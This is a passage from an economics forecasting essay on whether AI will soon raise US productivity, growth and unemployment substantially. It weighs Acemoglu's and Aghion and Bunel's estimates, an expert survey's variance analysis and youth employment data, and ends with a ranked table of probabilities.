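Even Erdil expects faster progress than the institute's panel. In spring 2026 the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The definition required AI to outperform nine in ten professionals on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Assuming the panel does agree before 2100, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it would do so by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050. Multiplying by 80% gives overall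 chances of about 20% and 40%. The experts answered before the autumn's results in mathematics, so their current estimates may be higher.

If AI matches experts in every field by the end of 2030, that result would favour the invented 60% forecast over the 20% one by 3 to 1, and if it doesn't, the result would favour the 20% forecast by 2 to 1. Tasks that models still do badly should provide useful evidence sooner. If METR's researchers started to find AI-designed tests useful in 2027, that would support Patel's view more than another record in mathematics would, because both sides already expect more such records.

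## Whether language models will soon have large economic effects

A forecaster has to define "large" and "soon" in numbers before putting odds on the claim. A useful measure is labour productivity, or output per hour worked. In the five years to 2025, US labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year, according to Karger and colleagues. If AI added one percentage point to that, the rate would be about 3%. So one testable version of the claim is that US labour productivity will grow by an average of at least 3% a year from 2027 to 2031. At 3% a year, an hour of work would produce about 5% more by the end of 2031 than at the old rate.

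An extra point a year is a high threshold. By one estimate, the technology boom of the late 1990s added 0.65 points a year to total factor productivity (TFP). Conversable Economist's *How Much Will AI Increase Productivity* (2025) quotes a higher estimate, of up to 1 to 1.5 points a year in the decade from the mid-1990s. Estimates for a boom that ended twenty years ago still differ by a factor of two, so economists may also disagree in 2032 about how much of any growth came from AI.

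AI will have a large economic effect only if five things are true. AI has to be able to do the work, and firms have to find it worth using. The tasks it does have to make up a large share of the economy, and it has to save a lot on each one. Finally, the savings have to lead to extra output instead of being lost to checking AI's work and idle time.

### Acemoglu's calculation

The economist Daron Acemoglu turned most of these steps into a multiplication. If firms save 10% on tasks that account for 5% of all costs, the economy's total costs fall by 0.5%, and the same resources can produce about 0.5% more. Economists call this result Hulten's theorem. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applied it with four inputs:

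- AI could help with tasks that make up 19.9% of the economy.
- Within ten years, firms will find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those tasks.
- AI will cut labour costs by 27% on the tasks where firms use it.
- Labour makes up 57% of the cost of those tasks.

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.007

This raises TFP by 0.7% over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu then lowered the ten-year figure to less than 0.53%, because the early experiments tested tasks that are easy to learn. A tax return has a right answer, but a doctor diagnosing a cough has to weigh many details and may never find out whether the diagnosis was correct.

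Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, used the same formula with different inputs and got 0.68 points a year. The last column below shows Acemoglu's result with only one input changed.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | TFP growth added per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy AI could help with | 19.9% | 60% | 0.21 points |
| Share of those tasks where AI is profitable | 23% | 50% | 0.15 points |
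| Saving on labour costs | 27% | 40% | 0.10 points |
| Labour's share of costs | 57% | 57% | 0.07 points |
| All of the changes together | | | 0.68 points |

Together, the three changes make the result almost ten times as large, although none has a large effect alone. They multiply it by about 3, 2.2 and 1.5.

The biggest difference comes from how researchers decide what AI could help with. The 19.9% comes from a study of which tasks language models could speed up considerably, and the 60% from a study of the abilities each job requires. The 60% is a share of jobs, not of the economy, so Aghion and Bunel had to assume that the two shares are similar.

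The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, which found that AI was worth its price for only that share of suitable tasks. Acemoglu in effect assumed the share would stay the same for ten years. Aghion and Bunel allowed the cost of computing to fall by 22% a year, which raises the share to about 50%. If costs halved every year, the share would reach about 80%.

Acemoglu estimated the saving on labour by averaging a 14% gain among customer service staff and a 40% gain in professional writing. Aghion and Bunel used 25% for customer service, because the gain grew after the first month, and added an experiment with a 56% gain among programmers. Acemoglu had left that experiment out because its task was too narrow. The formula gives 0.07 percentage points a year with Aghion and Bunel's lowest value for every input, and 1.24 with their highest.

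Newer evidence suggests that Acemoglu's figure is too low. The first three inputs together imply that AI will save about 1.2% of the economy's labour costs over ten years. In the survey that Nordqvist describes, workers reported time savings equal to 2.2% of all working hours by May 2026. They may have overestimated, and some of the saved time may have produced nothing. But the reported savings would have to be cut by almost half to bring them down to the ten-year figure.

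### Why other estimates are higher

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects 14 forecasts of how much AI will add to annual economic growth. They range from Acemoglu's 0.07 percentage points to 30, and most are below 1.5. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Penn Wharton Budget Model, 2025) follows Acemoglu's method but assumes that AI could substantially affect 40% of the economy and that labour savings will grow over time. It estimates a 1.5% gain by 2035, or about 0.15 percentage points a year.

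*Miracle or Myth*, a study from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), puts the gain at 0.25 to 0.6 points of TFP a year. It assumes a 30% saving per task and models how industries affect one another. Cheaper legal work, for example, lowers costs for the firms that hire lawyers. But industries that AI barely improves can take up a growing share of spending, which lowers the average gain. *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity*, a later review by OECD economists Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025), gives a similar range of 0.3 to 0.7 points.

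These TFP figures understate the effect on labour productivity, because firms that become more productive also tend to invest more. The OECD's range for labour productivity is 0.4 to 0.9 points, about one and a half times its range for TFP. At the same ratio, Aghion and Bunel's 0.68 would become about one point, just enough to count as large, and Acemoglu's 0.07 would become about 0.1.

Aghion and Bunel's second method uses past technologies instead of tasks. Labour productivity growth rose by 1.3 percentage points in Europe when electricity spread in the 1920s, and by 0.8 points in the United States during the computing boom. This method probably overestimates the effect of a new technology, because it attributes the whole increase to the old technologies and leaves out technologies that never produced a boom.

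Some of the higher forecasts are not tied to particular years. Goldman Sachs predicted in 2023 that generative AI would add almost 1.5 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth for ten years after businesses had widely adopted it. If adoption took until 2035, that forecast could be right even if the claim about 2027 to 2031 was wrong.

Most of the task-based estimates also leave out improvements in AI itself. In *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI* (2025), Cunningham complains that Acemoglu, and Aghion and Bunel, in effect assume that AI will get no better. Aghion and Bunel do let it get cheaper, but not more capable. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's effects on the whole economy but dismisses its effect on science in a sentence. It argues that even a modest change, such as more fields using large amounts of computing to make discoveries, could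 double productivity growth. Aghion and Bunel accept that their own figure leaves out AI's effect on research.

### The case for explosive growth

The highest forecasts assume that AI will eventually do nearly everything. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, and his co-author Suh built a model that ranks tasks by how much computation they need. As computing power grows, machines can do harder tasks. While some tasks still need people, the limited number of workers holds back output. Once machines can do every task, firms can expand by building more machines. If full automation takes 20 years, the model gives growth of about 18% a year, with wages falling by about 85%.

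AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) describes the difference between Acemoglu's and Korinek's projections as 25-fold. But that compares Acemoglu's total for ten years with Korinek's figure for one year. The yearly figures differ by a factor of about 250. Korinek's 18% is also a conditional forecast that assumes full automation, so the two projections don't estimate the same thing.

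Some simple arithmetic shows why full automation matters so much. Suppose the economy needs every kind of task in fixed proportions, and AI does a share *s* of them for nothing. If all the workers move to the remaining tasks, output rises by a factor of

1 / (1 − *s*)

Automating 30% of tasks raises output by 43%, and automating half doubles it. Spread over ten years, these gains would be about 3.6% and 7% a year. Automating 90% would raise output tenfold, or about 26% a year over the same period. The last tasks people have to do therefore limit growth far out of proportion to their share of the economy.

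Growth could also speed up if AI does research. Its ideas would make computing cheaper, which would allow more AI systems to do research and produce more ideas. Karger and colleagues cite a review by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu that estimates a roughly 50% chance of growth far above historical rates by 2100, if AI becomes able to replace human labour in general. That estimate gives little support to a claim about 2031.

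Erdil also helped build GATE, an economic model from Epoch AI that projects growth of about 30% a year by 2035 under its standard assumptions. But Erdil doesn't expect such growth in the United States over the next ten years, because the model may be wrong. One reason for doubt is the model's estimate that the best amount to invest in AI in 2025 was about $25 trillion. Five of the largest technology companies made capital investments of about $450 billion that year, not all of it for AI. The model probably leaves out something that holds investors back, though they may instead have missed an extraordinary opportunity.

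In *AI and Explosive Growth Redux*, Epoch AI's researchers added some of these obstacles and reported that workers' difficulty in changing jobs and investors' uncertainty slowed growth less than they had expected. They recommended only moderate confidence, and rejected both the view that explosive growth is impossible and that it is almost certain.

Critics of the case for explosive growth point to bottlenecks outside the model, such as regulation and legal liability in medicine. Health care and education already make up a large part of the economy, and their share of spending will grow if AI makes other industries far more productive but does not do the same for these two. Economists call the resulting drag on average growth Baumol's cost disease.

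Research has bottlenecks too. AI Frontiers notes that AI now predicts the shapes of proteins in hours instead of months, but drug approvals take as long as before. An AI model can suggest millions of new materials, but somebody has to make and test them. If these obstacles last until 2031, a forecast of explosive growth by then would be wrong, even if they are overcome later.

### What economists expect

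Karger and colleagues published a survey in March 2026 that asked people to forecast AI progress and its economic effects separately. It ran from October 2025 to February 2026, and the final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public.

Only about 3% of the 4,866 invited experts completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. The economists who completed it were younger and more often European than those invited. The researchers gave more weight to the underrepresented groups, which barely changed the results. But weighting by experience and region can't correct the results if people with strong views on AI were more willing to spend a day on the survey.

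Participants estimated the probability of three scenarios for AI in 2030 and forecast economic growth under each. The scenarios described what AI could do as cheaply and reliably as a person, whether or not anyone was using it.

| Scenario for 2030 | Examples of what AI can do | Economists' average probability | Median forecast of yearly growth, 2025–29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of one-day freelance programming jobs; unloading dishwashers in some homes | 39% | 2.0% |
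| Moderate | Almost all five-day programming jobs; washing dishes as fast as people | 47% | 2.6% |
| Rapid | Most mental and physical tasks better than people; helping in any home or factory | 14% | 3.3% |

The median economist's overall forecast of 2.5% growth a year is higher than eight of nine forecasts by government agencies and other institutions, most of which were close to 2%. Economists gave three main reasons for not forecasting faster growth: new technologies take time to spread, an ageing population and trade wars will slow growth, and power plants and data centres take years to build.

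Even the rapid-progress scenario raised the median growth forecast by only 0.8 points, which seems small when AI in that scenario outdoes people at most tasks. This is partly because the forecast covers 2025 to 2029, while the scenario describes what AI can do by the end of 2030, so most of the growth would come before AI reached that level. Timing can't explain the forecasts for 2045 to 2049. For those years, the median economist still expected only 3.5% growth after rapid progress, while the median AI expert expected 5.3%.

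Another possible reason, the researchers suggest, is that their survey prominently displayed historical growth rates. People who see decades of growth between 2% and 4% may be reluctant to enter 8%.

The economists' median forecasts for labour productivity growth were 2.0% a year under slow AI progress, 2.5% under moderate progress and 3.2% under rapid progress. By the 3% threshold, the typical economist therefore expects large effects soon only if AI progress is rapid.

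### Is the dispute about AI or about economics?

Karger and colleagues quote Cunningham's view that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". If that is right, optimists and sceptics would make similar economic forecasts if they agreed on what AI will be able to do.

The researchers tested this by splitting the variance of the economists' forecasts (the average squared distance from the mean) by source. The calculation treats a growth rate as the result of drawing a scenario at random, then an economist, then a rate from that economist's forecast for the scenario. It combines the slow and moderate scenarios. The table shows how much each source of variation contributes to the variance in growth to 2030.

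| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth in a given scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth in a given scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Most of the variance comes from each economist's own stated uncertainty. About 98% of the variance that comes from disagreement between economists is due to their different forecasts of growth in a given scenario. This contradicts Cunningham's view, since economists who agreed about AI would still disagree about the economy.

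The middle half of economists put the chance of rapid progress between about 7% and 20%. If rapid progress adds about one percentage point to growth, that 13-point difference changes the overall growth forecast by only 0.13 points. But when the economists assumed rapid progress, the middle half of their growth forecasts ran from 2.9% to 4.5%, a gap of 1.6 points.

The method doesn't always give this answer. In the researchers' hypothetical example, one forecaster gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects it to bring 8% growth, while another gives it a 10% chance and expects 6% growth. Without rapid progress, both expect growth of little more than 2%. Disagreement about which scenario will happen accounts for 11% of the variance in this example, and disagreement about growth in a given scenario accounts for only 3%.

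Cunningham could still be right about the wider debate. The published forecasts he compared range from 0.07 to 30 points, and few of the surveyed economists are near the top of that range. The scenarios are also broad. If one economist imagines AI progress that barely qualifies as rapid and another imagines something far more powerful, their disagreement about AI shows up in the calculation as a disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues think this had little effect, because participants' written explanations suggested they understood the scenarios in similar ways.

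### Whether 14% is still reasonable

The economists' 14% may already have been too low when the survey closed. In February 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel about the same scenarios, and the median economist on the panel gave rapid progress a 20% probability, compared with a median of 10% in the main survey. The panel has different members, so this doesn't show that anyone changed their mind.

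Since then, AI has advanced quickly on mental tasks. In the slow scenario for 2030, AI can do half of one-day programming jobs, but the best public models already had a time horizon of up to 27 hours in November. This and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis make slow progress look much less likely.

The case for rapid progress is weaker, because that scenario also needs robots that can work in any home or factory, and models that people can trust with whole jobs. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) describes two tests in which AI performance depended heavily on the kind of work. On well-defined professional tasks, judges rated the work of a model released in March 2026 as good as or better than that of human experts 83% of the time. On freelance projects that take people several days, the best AI system at that time produced acceptable work about 4% of the time. Newer models should do better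 on both, but even the leading ones fell short when Epoch AI tested them on its own work.

Suppose a forecaster thinks this year's events were twice as likely if AI is heading for moderate progress as for slow progress, and four times as likely if it is heading for rapid progress. Bayes' rule then changes the economists' probabilities as follows.

| Scenario | Survey | After 2026's events |
|---|---|---|
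| Slow | 39% | 20% |
| Moderate | 47% | 50% |
| Rapid | 14% | 30% |

Doubling the chance of rapid progress raises expected growth only from about 2.5% to 2.7% when the economists' growth forecasts are weighted by these probabilities. Someone who thought rapid progress would bring 10% growth would raise their forecast by about 1.3 percentage points. The same news about AI should therefore change people's economic forecasts by very different amounts.

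Economists remain far from sure whether language models will soon have large economic effects. In July 2026 more than 200 of them, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a statement about AI that was organised with help from Korinek, who said, "We are driving in the fog" (Lichtenberg, 2026). This uncertainty is a good reason to use wide ranges, but not to favour high forecasts over low ones.

### Building AI and using it

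Spending on AI equipment accounts for part of the fast growth in the third quarter of 2026, but it doesn't show that AI is making anyone more productive.

Investment adds to growth only while it is rising. Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies in a $30 trillion economy raise their yearly spending on data centres from $400 billion to $700 billion. The extra $300 billion adds one percentage point to growth that year. If half of the extra spending goes on imported chips, the contribution falls to half a point, because imports are not part of domestic output. If companies spend $700 billion again the next year, they add nothing to growth, and if they cut back to $400 billion, they reduce it.

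TFP helps separate the two effects. When a company buys more equipment, both output and capital rise, so TFP shouldn't change much. When staff use AI to produce more with the same equipment and hours, TFP rises. TFP grew by about 1% a year in the five years to 2025, which isn't a boom, and the median economist expected growth of 1.2% a year to 2030. Tawil reports that some economists, including Erik Brynjolfsson and Jason Furman, think AI has begun to affect productivity statistics, but others disagree.

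An effect could exist but be hard to see. If workers had turned all the time they reported saving into output, labour productivity would have grown by about 0.6 percentage points a year more than otherwise since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Productivity growth often changes by that much from one year to the next for other reasons. A better test is whether productivity in industries that use a lot of AI but don't make it, such as law and accounting, rises faster than it did before 2023 and faster than in industries that use little AI. Data centre construction couldn't explain such a rise.

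### Jobs for young workers

Some economists have looked for early effects on jobs. Brynjolfsson and two colleagues found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen since late 2022 relative to that of other workers. They first estimated the relative fall at 13%, and by November 2025 their estimate was 16%. For example, if employment grew by 10% elsewhere and fell by 8% in the exposed jobs, the relative fall would be about 16%.

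Older workers in the same occupations did not lose jobs in this way. That fits the idea that AI can replace a beginner's textbook knowledge more easily than experience. But a study of Danish workers found similar falls in employment among young people, and these had little connection with whether their employers had adopted AI. If AI were the main cause, the falls should have been larger at the firms that used it. Another study found that employment had grown more slowly in US industries exposed to AI than in other industries, but that wages in the exposed industries had not fallen.

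The United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict, according to a report from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that Axios described in *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026). White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had gained 4.4 million jobs. The shortfall came from firms hiring fewer people, not from layoffs, and the report names AI as a possible cause.

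AI is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The fall began only a few months after ChatGPT's release, when few firms had done much with it. Interest rates had also risen sharply, and many technology companies were cutting back after hiring too many people during the pandemic. The size of the gap also depends on assuming that the old trend would have continued. AI may have become a more important cause since the fall began, and comparing hiring at similar firms that use it more and less would be the best way to find out.

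Executives have predicted much larger effects. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. In April 2026 Tawil still attributed to Amodei the view that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and that new jobs would probably not make up for all the lost ones. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has predicted that "whole classes of jobs" will disappear while society becomes much richer. Nobody can score Altman's prediction because it has no date or number. Amodei gave both, but he said only that these effects "could" happen, without giving a probability.

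Losing half of entry-level white-collar jobs would not by itself produce 10% unemployment. If such jobs were a tenth of all jobs (an invented figure), losing half of them would eliminate 5% of all jobs. Unemployment would rise by five points only if everyone affected stayed in the labour force and found no other work. Five percent of today's labour force is more than eight million people, about twelve times the fall in white-collar employment since April 2023.

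The economists in the March survey expected unemployment of 5% in 2030, or 6% if AI progress was rapid. Young people who give up looking for work don't count as unemployed, so the unemployment rate could understate the harm. With rapid progress, the median economist expected about 59% of adults to be working or looking for work in 2030, down from 62.6% at the start of 2025.

### Six claims in order of likelihood

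The table ranks six claims from near-certain to very unlikely. The ranges are the author's judgement, based on the evidence above.

| Claim | Probability (author's judgement) | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| In 2027, employed Americans will use generative AI for more than 6.3% of working hours, the figure for May 2026. | 95–99% | Use is already rising, and individuals can use AI without their firms reorganising. |
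| By the end of 2030, most published estimates will say that using AI has raised US TFP by at least 0.7% in total. | 60–80% | Reported time savings are already large, but some of that time may not become output. |
| US labour productivity will grow by an average of at least 3% a year from 2027 to 2031. | 15–30% | The typical economist expects this only after rapid progress, and firms are slow to reorganise. |
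| US real GDP will grow by more than 5% in 2030. | 3–8% | Since 1985 this has happened only in the recovery from the pandemic. |
| US unemployment will average at least 10% in 2030. | 2–6% | Economists expect about 5%, and most displaced workers would have to stay out of work. |
| US real GDP will grow by more than 10% in at least one year from 2027 to 2031. | 0.3–2% | AI would have to automate most work and overcome its bottlenecks within five years. |

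The range for labour productivity comes partly from the three scenarios. Suppose the chance of reaching 3% is 55% under rapid progress, 20% under moderate progress and 5% under slow progress. The overall chance is then about 19% with the economists' original probabilities for the scenarios, and about 27% with those probabilities updated for this year's events. Even a forecaster who was certain of rapid progress would put the chance at only 55%.
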